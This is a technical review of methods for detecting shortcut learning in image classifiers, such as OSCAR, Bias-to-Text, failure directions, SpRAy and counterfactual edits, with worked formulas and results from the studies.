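Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and lightened pictures only when the network had learned the shortcut. A user would want this behavior, but the effect was small, and deconvolution had failed to tell the watermark networks apart.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They controlled the watermark and the lightness but not the rest of the picture, so the animal may sometimes have scored at least as high as the watermark. They used one standard type of network and left the explanation methods at their default settings.

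The measure also discards the signs of the scores, and signed maps of the "dog" score might distinguish better between the confounded and balanced networks. The five methods did not include Grad-CAM.

### What the small difference is worth

All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. A comparison between models depends on this difference. If a map is roughly the sum of the effects of the picture and of what the model learned, subtracting the reference model's map from the suspect model's removes the effect of the picture and leaves the effect of the difference in what the models learned.

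The 2% to 3% figure understates that change because it pools photographs with and without watermarks. For watermarked cats, the standard errors in the supplement imply that the Integrated Gradients ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.24 across photographs, so the gap between 1.89 and 1.72 is about 0.7 standard deviations. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a random map from the confounded networks would have the higher ratio about 69% of the time. That is too unreliable to judge one photograph, but an average over several hundred would show the difference easily.

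It is less certain that the comparison would reveal a shortcut. The tiny p-values come from 1,440 photographs, with scores averaged over only five networks of each kind. An analyst usually has one suspect network, and even two networks trained on identical data can produce different maps. It would be sensible to train several reference models and check that the suspect differs from them more than they differ from each other.

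The choice of reference matters even more. Under Integrated Gradients, the confounded networks gave the watermark 0.17 more importance than the balanced networks did, but 0.55 less than the networks trained on photographs without watermarks. An analyst who removed all watermarked photographs before training the reference would conclude that the suspect model was unusually insensitive to watermarks. The reference has to be trained on data where the feature appears often enough for the network to adapt to it but doesn't predict the class.

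Other subtractions don't solve the problem. Subtracting a network's map of the unmarked photograph from its map of the marked one makes the watermark stand out more, but for all three kinds of network. Comparing classes can also mislead, since the edge filter, which uses no model, gave the watermark a ratio of 1.79 on cats and 1.58 on dogs.

Explanations don't always peak on the most salient part of an image. In Birchfield's small experiment with a white square on pictures of cars, Grad-CAM usually peaked in the right corner even when the square was missing, although an empty corner has nothing salient in it. Birchfield attributes this to the way Grad-CAM averages gradients over a whole feature map, which smooths out noise in individual pixels. The square was also a much more reliable sign of the class than the watermark.

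### OSCAR: comparing three models

A reference model shows that the suspect model differs from a sounder one, but not what the difference has to do with a particular shortcut. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, add a third model for this purpose. Their method, OSCAR, deals with attributes such as a patient's sex, which a network can often detect in a medical image even when people can't see how. It has seven steps:

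1. Take the suspect model and train two more. The reference model learns the same task from data balanced for the attribute, and the attribute model learns to predict the attribute from the same balanced data.
2. Make an attribution map for each model and each test image, normally with Grad-CAM.
3. Divide every image into the same regions, average the scores in each region, and rank the regions from most to least important.
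4. Take each region's median rank over all the test images, which gives one profile per model.
5. Measure how closely the suspect's profile matches the attribute model's profile after allowing for the reference model's profile.
6. Shuffle the regions 10,000 times to see how often chance produces a match as close.
7. Map how much each region contributes to the match.

Step 5 uses a partial correlation. A straight-line fit predicts the suspect's ranks from the reference model's ranks, and a second fit does the same for the attribute model. The partial correlation is the correlation between what the two fits leave unexplained. Writing S for the suspect, A for the attribute model and R for the reference, an equivalent formula is

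ρ = (r_SA − r_SR × r_AR) / √((1 − r_SR²)(1 − r_AR²))

where r_SA is the ordinary correlation between the profiles of S and A, and so on. Suppose S and A each correlate at 0.8 with the reference. If they correlate at 0.64 with each other, ρ is zero, because the reference accounts for all of their similarity. If they correlate at 0.9, ρ is 0.72.

For step 7, let z be a region's unexplained rank after standardisation. The region's contribution is z_S × z_A, and the contributions of all n regions add up to (n − 1)ρ. A region contributes positively if both models rank it higher than the reference would predict or if both rank it lower, so a bright region on this map is not always one that the suspect model uses.

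Achara and colleagues tested three tasks: recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The attribute was always the person's recorded sex or gender. For the faces and X-rays, they trained the suspect models on 10,000 images, only 50 of which were conflicting examples. In the face data, this meant that nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men.

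| Task | Network | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Blond hair | Inception v3 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Fluid around the lungs | ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Inception v3 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 3D ResNet-50 | 0.89 |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images, including grids and patches that follow edges. The brain scans were divided into 95 anatomical regions using an atlas. The contribution maps for hair colour highlighted the lower part of the face, which has a lot of information about gender but little hair. For the X-rays, the contributions were spread over much of the image.

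### Adding conflicting examples

High correlations in faulty models mean little unless sounder models have lower ones. Achara and colleagues therefore retrained the suspect models, raising the share of conflicting examples in the training data from 0.5% to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero for X-rays and from strongly positive to negative for faces.

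They interpret the negative values as a sign that gender cues are confined to a few places in faces but are diffuse in X-rays. This is plausible but speculative, and they note that the models may not follow such human explanations. The practical difficulty for an analyst is that zero does not clearly separate models with a shortcut from models without one.

The ordinary correlation between the suspect and attribute models, which leaves out the reference model, changed less as conflicting examples were added, so including the reference model helped. A standard alternative, a probe, was even less informative. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the network's internal features. For ResNet-50 on faces, its AUROC was 0.982 with 50 conflicting examples and 0.972 for the balanced reference model. On X-rays, it was 0.924 and 0.909.

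The probe failed to detect the shortcut because it only measures whether a network contains information about gender. A network can contain this information without using it to decide on hair colour. The probe had some sensitivity, since its AUROC for Inception v3 on X-rays fell from 0.877 to 0.758. But an analyst who took a reading of 0.97 from a balanced model as evidence of a shortcut would be raising a false alarm.

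### Does the salience problem affect OSCAR?

Clark's results don't apply directly to OSCAR. OSCAR mainly uses Grad-CAM, which Clark and colleagues did not test, and its suspect models were trained on far more skewed data. All three models are also given the same test images, so a salient area should be highlighted for all of them, including the reference.

Ranking the regions makes OSCAR immune to differences in scale, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranks unchanged. But it doesn't remove the problem, because if a watermark is the brightest region in every model's map, it will rank first in every profile. Ranking could even hide the small difference that Clark and colleagues found, since a region that is already first can't rise higher.

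The partial correlation also does not remove everything the models share. Suppose the three profiles share only a pattern that comes from the images, each profile has its own noise, and every pair correlates at 0.8. Then ρ = (0.8 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.44 even though there is no shortcut, because a noisy reference captures only part of the shared pattern. When all three correlations equal r, the formula reduces to r/(1 + r), which is at most 0.5. The reported values are well above 0.5, but the limit is higher if the reference follows the image pattern less closely than the other two models do.

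The permutation test isn't conclusive, because it probably underestimates how often two unrelated heatmaps would match by chance. For images of this size, Grad-CAM stretches the 7 × 7 grid of ResNet-50's last layer over the whole picture, so neighbouring regions of a heatmap tend to have similar scores. Shuffling the regions destroys this smoothness.

The experiment with conflicting examples is better evidence, because salience alone can't explain why the partial correlation fell while the test images and explanation method stayed the same. Some example LRP maps support the same conclusion. On the same photographs, the suspect and attribute models' maps were concentrated on the face, while the reference model's map was concentrated on the hair.

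Achara and colleagues also used the contribution maps to change the models. They reduced the weight of internal features in regions that matched the attribute model and increased it in regions that matched the reference. For ResNet-50 on faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%, but it stayed at 21% on average when they moved the weights to the wrong places. For Inception v3 on faces, it rose from 17% to 38%. On X-rays, it rose four points with one network and fell one point with the other.

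OSCAR requires group labels, enough data to train a balanced reference model, and images aligned well enough that a given region shows the same thing in each. Achara and colleagues had trouble balancing their data because they could find only 1,374 blond men for the training set and too few brain scans for an exact match. An analyst with group labels and a balanced test set can already calculate worst-group accuracy, which exposes the fault without heatmaps. OSCAR adds an indication of where in the image the shortcut may be.

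### Separate maps for groups of images

Averaging over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the partial correlations for each image separately. "Shortcut alignment" is the match between the suspect and attribute models after controlling for the reference model. "Task alignment" is the match between the suspect and reference models after controlling for the attribute model. The paper then sorts the images into eight groups by the similarity of their contribution maps.

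They tested ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on five datasets: faces, chest X-rays, birds pasted onto land or water, tissue samples from several medical centres, and skin lesions from two sources. To test whether the groups help find errors, they used the labels in half of the test set to estimate each group's error rate, then picked the 20% of images in the other half with the highest estimated risk. The table compares this method with other ways of picking 20%, across the ten combinations of dataset and network.

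| How the images were picked | Average share of errors found | Range |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 20% | – |
| Highest shortcut alignment | 27% | 17–37% |
| Groups based on the suspect model's maps alone | 36% | 22–70% |
| Groups based on all three models | 50% | 32–74% |
| Lowest task alignment | 55% | 35–80% |

Using the reference model clearly helped, since maps from the suspect model alone revealed far fewer errors on average. The best sign of an error was a difference between the suspect's map and the reference model's. Resemblance to the attribute model was a poor guide to errors, and on the tissue samples it did no better than chance. A difference from the reference model's map doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut, because a model can differ from a more accurate one for many reasons. An analyst who has both models could also list the images on which the models' predictions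 disagree, which might work as well and needs no maps.

Masking the image regions with the highest task contributions lowered accuracy in every case, by up to 27 percentage points. Masking the regions with the highest shortcut contributions changed accuracy by −4 to +2 points. If those regions contained the shortcut, masking them should have narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups, but more often the gap widened. This may be partly because masked images look unlike anything in the training data. Suppressing shortcut regions and amplifying task regions in the networks' internal features worked better, narrowing the gap by 0.1 to 13 points with maps averaged over each group.

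The results also depend on which reference model the analyst trains. Achara and colleagues kept the suspect model fixed and retrained the reference. The group maps hardly changed, but for ResNet-50 on tissue samples the share of errors found dropped from 54% to 39%. The reference for that task was not very sound, since its accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst groups, compared with 40 for the suspect, even though its training data was roughly balanced.

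### Comparing with other inputs instead of another model

Training a balanced reference is impossible without group labels, and often impractical for a large model. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same model's behaviour on other inputs as the baseline. The method looks for predictions that depend unusually on either the image or the text in classifiers that take both, such as an X-ray and a report.

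The method first searches for an edited image and text that together change the predicted class. It then restores the original image, the original text, or both, and records the score v of the original class each time. The contributions are

Image = v(image restored) − v(neither restored)
Text = v(text restored) − v(neither restored)
Interaction = v(both) − v(image restored) − v(text restored) + v(neither restored)

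The score might be −2 with neither the image nor the text restored, 3 with only the image, −1 with only the text and 4 with both. The image then contributes 5, the text 1 and their interaction 0. The method compares these three contributions with those of a reference population, such as 100 or 200 training inputs, and flags predictions that lie far from their neighbours.

Hasić and colleagues planted a hospital marker in 6% of a set of chest X-ray studies, always with the label "abnormal". They also planted a corner marker and a telltale line of text in pictures of handwritten digits, each in 2% of the data. They tested the method on examples where the shortcut conflicted with the correct label and the model had followed the shortcut. With a threshold that flags roughly the most unusual 10%, the method detected all the image shortcuts and 74% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. The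 test groups were very small, with at most 15 inputs each.

Clark's criticism applies much less to this method, because its scores come from changes in the model's output when parts of the input change. A bright watermark that has no effect on the output would add nothing to the score. The method's weakness is its reference population. The planted shortcuts were rare, so predictions that used them looked unusual. If 80% of dog images had a watermark, relying on it would be normal for the model, and the method could miss it. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not detect common shortcuts.

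An unusual prediction can also be sound. When the method was applied to a commercial model that answers questions about 47 skin conditions, the text's share of the contributions rose from 30% for the shortest case descriptions to 53% for the longest. A model should probably rely more on a description that contains more information. An analyst who compared long cases with a reference population of short ones might therefore wrongly flag many of the long ones.

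## Finding unknown shortcuts in ordinary datasets

Pasting a watermark into test images or training a reference model on balanced data only helps if somebody already suspects the watermark. An analyst who has no particular shortcut in mind can look for something that the misclassified images of a class have in common, or sort the explanations for a class into groups and look for a group in which the classifier used something odd.

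Developers usually test such methods on datasets with a known fault so they can check the results, but they give the method no information about the fault. Some of the studies also found previously unknown faults.

### Naming what the errors share

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, describe a method called Bias-to-Text, which puts the common feature into words. It handles one true class at a time, so it holds the label fixed:

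1. Run the classifier on images of the class and separate the errors from the correct predictions.
2. Use a captioning model to write a sentence about each misclassified image.
3. Extract the words that recur in these captions.
4. Score each word by how much better it fits the errors than the correct predictions.

The last step uses CLIP, a model that converts both images and text into vectors and places matching ones close together. The score of a word a is

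score(a) = sim(a, errors) − sim(a, correct predictions)

where sim is the average cosine similarity between the word's vector and the vectors of the images. A word like "bird" fits both sets about equally well, so it scores close to zero.

One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water. For misclassified waterbirds, the keywords included "forest", "woods" and "bamboo", which scored 2.85. (The published scores must have been multiplied by some constant, probably 100, because two cosines can't differ by more than 2.) "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's annotation, which only distinguishes land from water.

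To check the scores, Kim and colleagues calculated what they call subgroup accuracy, which was 0.29 for "bamboo". This is an AUROC rather than a percentage of correct predictions, so in random pairs of one correctly classified and one misclassified waterbird, the correctly classified one looks more like "bamboo" only about 29% of the time. Across the keywords for waterbirds, the correlation between score and subgroup accuracy was −0.95, which they take as evidence that a higher score indicates a stronger bias.

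That correlation is less impressive than it looks. Both numbers seem to come from comparing the same similarities in the same two sets of images, one by subtracting averages and the other by ranking, so they would almost have to agree.

A retraining experiment provides more convincing evidence. Kim and colleagues assigned each training image to the keyword group it most resembled, then used these groups instead of human annotations in Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.7%, compared with 89.9% with the dataset's own group labels. On a blond-hair recognition task, where the keyword was "man", it rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, compared with 90.0% with the dataset's labels. The keywords had therefore identified the right groups. However, the method relied on a little prior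 knowledge of the Waterbirds groups, because images were matched to the phrase "a photo of a bird in the" followed by the keyword, which fits only groups that are places.

Kim and colleagues also searched datasets without a particular fault in mind. In ImageNet, images of ants mistaken for bees had the keyword "flower", and images of horizontal bars mistaken for swings had "playground". In Dollar Street, a collection of images of household objects from countries with different incomes, misclassified stoves had the keyword "fire", and misclassified wardrobes had "cave" because wardrobes in poorer countries often stood in dark rooms. Some keywords revealed wrong labels instead. For example, "bee" came up for misclassified images labeled as flies because some of them showed bees.

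The main keywords didn't depend much on the captioning model. Kim and colleagues tried five, and all of them produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach". But captioning models learn mostly from pictures on the web, and Kim and colleagues warn that they may not produce useful captions for medical or satellite images. A captioning model might also describe the horse in a photograph but leave out the small tag in the corner, and then the tag could never become a keyword.

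### Learning a direction that separates the errors

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) finds patterns in a model's errors without using captions. It converts the held-out images of a class into CLIP vectors and trains a linear classifier to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. The direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary is the "failure direction". The further an image lies along it, the more likely the original model is to misclassify it.

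The method uses CLIP's vectors because the original model's vectors may be misleading. For example, a model that has memorised the few images of old women in its training data may represent them quite differently from new images of old women.

To name the failure direction, Jain and colleagues take a generic caption r, such as "a photo of a person", and a more detailed one c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". They then check how closely c − r, rescaled to length 1, aligns with that direction. Subtracting r leaves only what the extra detail contributes. They also check whether the errors follow a pattern by testing the linear classifier on images it wasn't fitted to. If the errors have nothing in common, it should do no better than chance.

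The researchers tested the method on a model that classifies faces as young or old. They had selected the training images so that old men and young women were over-represented. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors, and the best-matching captions pointed to gender. The stronger the correlation between age and gender in the training data, the more accurate the linear classifier was on new images.

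In the main experiment, the held-out images were balanced for age and gender, which gave the method plenty of conflicting examples. An analyst who doesn't know about the gender problem wouldn't know to balance the data for it. Jain and colleagues also tried unbalanced sets, which are closer to what such an analyst would have.

### Looking for the change that would correct a mistake

The only information Bias-to-Text and failure directions use about a classifier is which images it got right and wrong. Two classifiers with the same errors would therefore get the same description, even if they relied on different features.

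In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) use the classifier's internals. They start with a library of 170 named concepts, including objects, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes, and image qualities such as blur. As in TCAV, they train a linear classifier to find a direction inside the network for each concept, using 100 images with the concept and 100 without. They drop two concepts that the network's activations don't represent well enough, which leaves 168.

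For a misclassified image x with true label y, the method then searches for the mixture of concepts that would correct the prediction. It minimises

loss(y, t(b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

Here b(x) is the image's vector inside the network, cᵢ is the direction of concept i, wᵢ is how much of that direction to add, and t is the rest of the network, which turns the vector into class scores. The first term is small when the altered vector gets the correct label. The other two terms penalise large weights. One of them, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to zero, so the explanation involves only a few concepts.

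The weights also have limits, so the method can't add snow to an image that already has snow, remove stripes from one without stripes, or add more of a concept than the training images contained. In one example, a network mistook a zebra for an African hunting dog, and the explanation was that more stripes and fewer polka dots would help correct the prediction.

To test the method, Abid and colleagues designed 20 training sets of animal photographs. In each, one class always appeared with the same feature. For example, every dog might be in snow. A network trained on such data should misclassify dogs without snow, and the right explanation is that adding snow would correct the mistake. The team reports that the method accurately identified the planted feature from a single misclassified image.

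This is closer than a keyword to being evidence of what the model relies on, because the classifier's own output has to change. It isn't conclusive, though, because with 168 directions available, the search can probably find a mixture that corrects almost any mistake, whether or not that mixture is related to the cause. A concept's direction may also represent features that accompany the concept, such as brightness, since photographs of snow tend to be bright. Like TCAV, the method can consider only the concepts it is given, and a list of 170 everyday concepts is more likely to include the shortcut for photographs of animals than for X-rays.

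### What a description of errors leaves open

A second experiment by Jain and colleagues shows that a description of errors reveals little about their cause. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. In each class, they removed most of one subclass from the training data, for example most of the beavers from "aquatic mammals". The caption that best matched the errors named the depleted subclass in 80% of the classes, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

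This method finds weak spots well, but nobody had planted a shortcut in these data. The models did badly on beavers because they had seen so few of them. Yet "a photo of a beaver" is the same kind of answer as "a photo of an old woman" in the face experiment, where the model did rely on a spurious feature. More photographs of beavers should fix the models here, but the face model needs data that break the link between age and gender.

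The same doubt applies to some of the Dollar Street findings. A classifier that fails on stoves with open fires may just have learned what a stove looks like from photographs of modern kitchens, without using fire as evidence for any class.

Even when there is a shortcut, the keyword usually describes its opposite. Images of waterbirds in bamboo conflict with the shortcut, because the classifier presumably relies on water, which these images lack. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. The analyst still has to infer the shortcut from its exceptions, which is easy for bamboo and water but may not be for two textures in a tissue sample.

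Labels can help show whether flowers push a classifier towards "bee" or merely make ants hard to recognise. In the first case, the classifier should mistake ants on flowers for bees in particular, and it should miss bees more often away from flowers than on them. In the second, the errors should be spread over more classes and the bees should be unaffected. In the ImageNet study, the errors went to one class by design, because Kim and colleagues picked classes that the model often confused with one other class. Checking how often the classifier misses bees would therefore be more informative, and it requires only a count of bees with and without flowers.

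That study used CLIP both as the ImageNet classifier and to score the keywords. If CLIP represents ants on flowers oddly, this could affect both its errors and the keyword scores.

### Clustering the explanations for one class

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, doesn't need errors at all. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced it to save people from looking through thousands of heatmaps. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language, and many researchers now use the name for models that rely on shortcuts.) The procedure has five steps:

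1. Take the images of one class and make an LRP map of the class score for each.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20.
3. Link each map to the few maps that resemble it most, which turns the collection into a network of points and links.
4. Estimate how many separate groups the network contains, and assign each map to one.
5. Look at the images and maps in each group and decide whether the classifier is using something it shouldn't.

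Step 4 relies on a result from graph theory. Let W be the matrix of link strengths between maps, and let D be the diagonal matrix containing the total strength of each map's links. The matrix L = D − W, called the graph Laplacian, has as many zero eigenvalues as the network has separate pieces.

Suppose there are four maps, with a link of strength 1 between maps 1 and 2, another between maps 3 and 4, and no other links. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real groups are seldom completely separate, which we can represent with a weak link of strength 0.1 between maps 2 and 3. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump from 0.095 to 2 still indicates two groups. In SpRAy, a large jump of this kind suggests that the classifier has distinct ways of recognising the class.

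The label is used only to select the images in step 1. This helps when the data contain no conflicting examples, because a group of heatmaps focused on a watermark can stand out even if the classifier gets every image right. However, the output doesn't mark any group as faulty, so the person in step 5 has to judge which groups are.

### The horse watermark

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two models recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

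The network's maps for "horse" formed a single group, while the Fisher vector model's maps formed four. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions. The remaining two groups highlighted a source tag near the bottom of the picture, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such tags because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing them.

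Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, and when they added a tag to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the network's prediction. These edits test the classifier without a heatmap, which is important because Clark and colleagues have questioned how much a bright watermark on a heatmap proves.

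The edits are individual examples, but a comparison across the class supports the same conclusion. The Fisher vector model recognized horses considerably more often in photographs with the tag than in photographs without it. The tag made little difference for the network, which suggests that the tagged photographs weren't simply easier to classify.

People had already found the horse watermark, SpRAy's best-known result, by looking at individual heatmaps, and SpRAy found it again without using that knowledge. A less famous result from the same study is better evidence that clustering can reveal something new. The neural network accepted only square images, so the team had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane photographs, this usually added bands of plain blue sky. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted these bands, and changing the padding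 strongly affected the network's output. The team had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

### Searching a thousand classes

Researchers have since applied SpRAy to other data, including brain scans. But when a dataset has many classes, even looking at the groups of heatmaps takes too long. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore rank the 1,000 classes of ImageNet by how cleanly their heatmaps separate into groups. Their score is high when the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group, and they average it over several ways of grouping the heatmaps.

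Some high-ranking classes contained obvious candidates for shortcuts. One group of garbage truck images all had the same watermark. The class "carton" had two watermarks, one of which also appeared in other classes. In one group from the class "stole" (the garment), the maps highlighted the heads of shop mannequins.

To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each contained a likely shortcut. The score predicted their judgements well among the top 20 but was close to useless in the other two sets. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a class, but even some of the lowest-ranked classes had a likely shortcut, so a low score doesn't rule one out. The judgements were their own reading of the images, so these likely shortcuts are suspected faults in the model, not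 confirmed ones.

The class "swimming trunks" shows why a person still has to inspect the groups. The two most distinct of its 32 groups contained ordinary swimming trunks. The third most distinct contained bare male chests, which Anders and colleagues consider a shortcut, though others might call a bare chest reasonable evidence for swimming trunks.

They also measured how often SpRAy misses a shortcut that a network has learned. They made ten versions of a dataset of handwritten digits, each with a fifth of one digit's images in a distinctive colour, and trained a network on each version. The heatmaps separated clearly for six of the ten digits. Five of those six networks scored below 30% accuracy when every digit was in that colour, so they had learned the shortcut. The network for the digit 8 often mistook coloured digits for 8s as well, but its heatmaps didn't separate, so SpRAy missed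 the shortcut.

Clustering the network's activations instead of heatmaps may not work as well for finding natural shortcuts. Anders and colleagues tried an existing method that looks for outliers among the activations. When they added a grey patch to images of other classes and relabelled these as "airplane", the method detected them perfectly (AUROC 1.0). When they added the patch to a quarter of the real aeroplanes, it did no better than guessing, because the activations for a patched aeroplane still resemble those for other aeroplanes. Natural shortcuts nearly always appear in correctly labelled images, as in this second test.

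### Recovering group labels from heatmaps

If a cluster of heatmaps corresponds to the images with the shortcut, cluster membership can replace the group labels that many correction methods need. ExMap (2024) derives groups from heatmaps for this purpose. The 2026 method by Achara and colleagues also groups images by their heatmaps, but it needs group labels to start with.

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy recovers the groups when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. They used five two-class datasets. In four of them, they set the proportions so that a rare group had only 10 of 1,000 images. In one version, both classes had a rare group, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark and unsmiling faces with a bold one. In the other version, only one class did. They didn't change the proportions in the fifth dataset, which contains microscope images of ovarian follicles. Growing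 follicles are usually larger than immature ones, but size isn't a valid way to tell them apart.

The table shows what share of the images that SpRAy assigned to each rare group really belonged there.

| Dataset | Shortcut feature | Rare group in both classes | Rare group in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% | 100% |
| Smiling faces | Boldness of a watermark | 20% and 58% | No usable groups |
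| Breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 73% in one class, no usable groups in the other | 82% |
| Blond hair | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% | – |

SpRAy was reliable only for the artificial squares. It was surprisingly unreliable for watermarks, given that its original success was finding one. In the worst case, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with bold watermarks, and only six of them belonged there. Delzer and Bender suggest that the task was harder because every face had a watermark, and only its boldness varied.

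Rarity can't fully explain the poor results. In the tissue data with one rare group, SpRAy did fairly well on the rare group but badly on the other class, where the two hospitals had 250 images each. The two groups it found in that class were only 71% and 65% correct, while random assignment would give about 50%.

These figures are also probably better than an analyst could expect in practice. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps. They tried many settings, and the choice of network layer made the most difference. An intermediate layer worked best for the squares, while one of the last two layers usually worked best for the other datasets. They could recognise a good result because they knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that somebody without this knowledge could reproduce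 it.

Choosing settings that gave sensible-looking heatmaps didn't help with clustering. On the face data, maps that were easy to interpret often failed to form useful groups, while some rather poor-looking maps of the squares worked very well. The maps have to be consistent within a group and different between groups, and a person may not be able to see whether they are.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have revealed real shortcuts. In the tissue data, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few slides, all from the healthy class. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both as distractions from the features they were testing, but an analyst looking for unknown shortcuts would want to know about them. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether the models relied on either.

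Errors in the groups generally made the later corrections worse. One method, RR-ClArC, retrains a model to be less sensitive to the shortcut's direction inside the network. On smiling faces, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51% to 69% with the true group labels, but only to 57% with SpRAy's. On the squares, however, it reached 87% with SpRAy's groups, which were almost perfect, and 80% with the true labels. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images from each rare group for choosing settings, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

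### Too few conflicting examples

Rare exceptions are an even greater problem for methods that start from errors. On the tissue data with two rare groups, the uncorrected network had memorised the exceptions, so it classified all the training images correctly. It was 99% accurate on the 200 validation images, leaving two errors, but only 55% accurate on a large test set with equal numbers from every group.

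So the network was barely better than guessing once the hospital's colour cast stopped being useful, but an analyst would have had only two images, and Bias-to-Text only two captions, from which to discover this. If 30% of a class's images have some feature, two errors will both have it 9% of the time by chance, and a microscope image has many features. A failure direction fitted to two errors would be just as unreliable.

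Clustering can work even when the classifier makes no errors, but only if there are enough images of each kind to form a group. In the horse photographs and the coloured digits, about a fifth of the class had the shortcut. In Delzer and Bender's hardest cases, only ten images, 2% of the class, differed from the rest, and they may have had too little in common to form their own group. Clustering may also fail when the whole class has the shortcut. If every wolf stands in snow, all the maps for "wolf" may highlight snow in much the same way and form one large group, with no other group to compare it with.

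If a dataset has no exceptions to a shortcut, one option is to generate them. Delzer and Bender tested a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Bender had helped develop. A generative model edits each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher then decides whether the true class has also changed. Suppose an edit makes the watermark bolder and the classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling", although the mouth is the same. The teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and the edited face becomes a new conflicting example for training. This method also compares an explanation with a correct label, but the explanation is an altered image.

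The method needs no group labels, yet it had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine datasets and versions, even though its competitors had the true group labels. On smiling faces with two rare groups, it raised the average from 51% to 80%. On the tissue data with one rare group, the average did not change, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.

In these experiments, the teacher was another network, trained on balanced data, instead of a human expert. The network is a fair substitute for a person deciding whether a face is smiling, but it may perform better than an expert would on tissue samples, where the expert would have to judge whether an artificial image shows cancer.

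## Confirming a suspected feature by changing it

A keyword that the errors share or an odd group of heatmaps can point an analyst to a possible shortcut, but the pattern may have been caused by something that appears with the suspected feature, such as the grass behind the watermarked cars. The analyst can separate the two by erasing the watermark and leaving the grass unchanged.

Suppose the suspected feature goes with class k. The analyst takes an input x that has the feature, makes a copy x′ without it, and calculates

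Δp = p(k | x′) − p(k | x)

where p(k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. If the average over many pairs is clearly below zero, the feature was pushing the classifier towards k. Everything the two versions have in common cancels out. The spurious score works in the other direction, by adding the feature.

The hard part is making a copy that differs from the original only in the suspected feature and still looks like the inputs the classifier was built for. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence removes a negation word but also reverses the meaning, so even a perfect classifier would change its answer.

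### Chance findings among many candidates

Edits cost more than counts, so analysts usually screen a long list of candidates by counting and edit only the ones that pass. The longer the list, the more candidates will pass by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false findings among them. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank r at which

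p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ (r/m) × α

The r candidates with the smallest p-values then pass. If the tests are independent and α is 0.05, on average at most 5% of the candidates that pass will be false findings. For example, suppose five candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.6. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The one at 0.045 fails, although it would count as significant if it were the only candidate tested.

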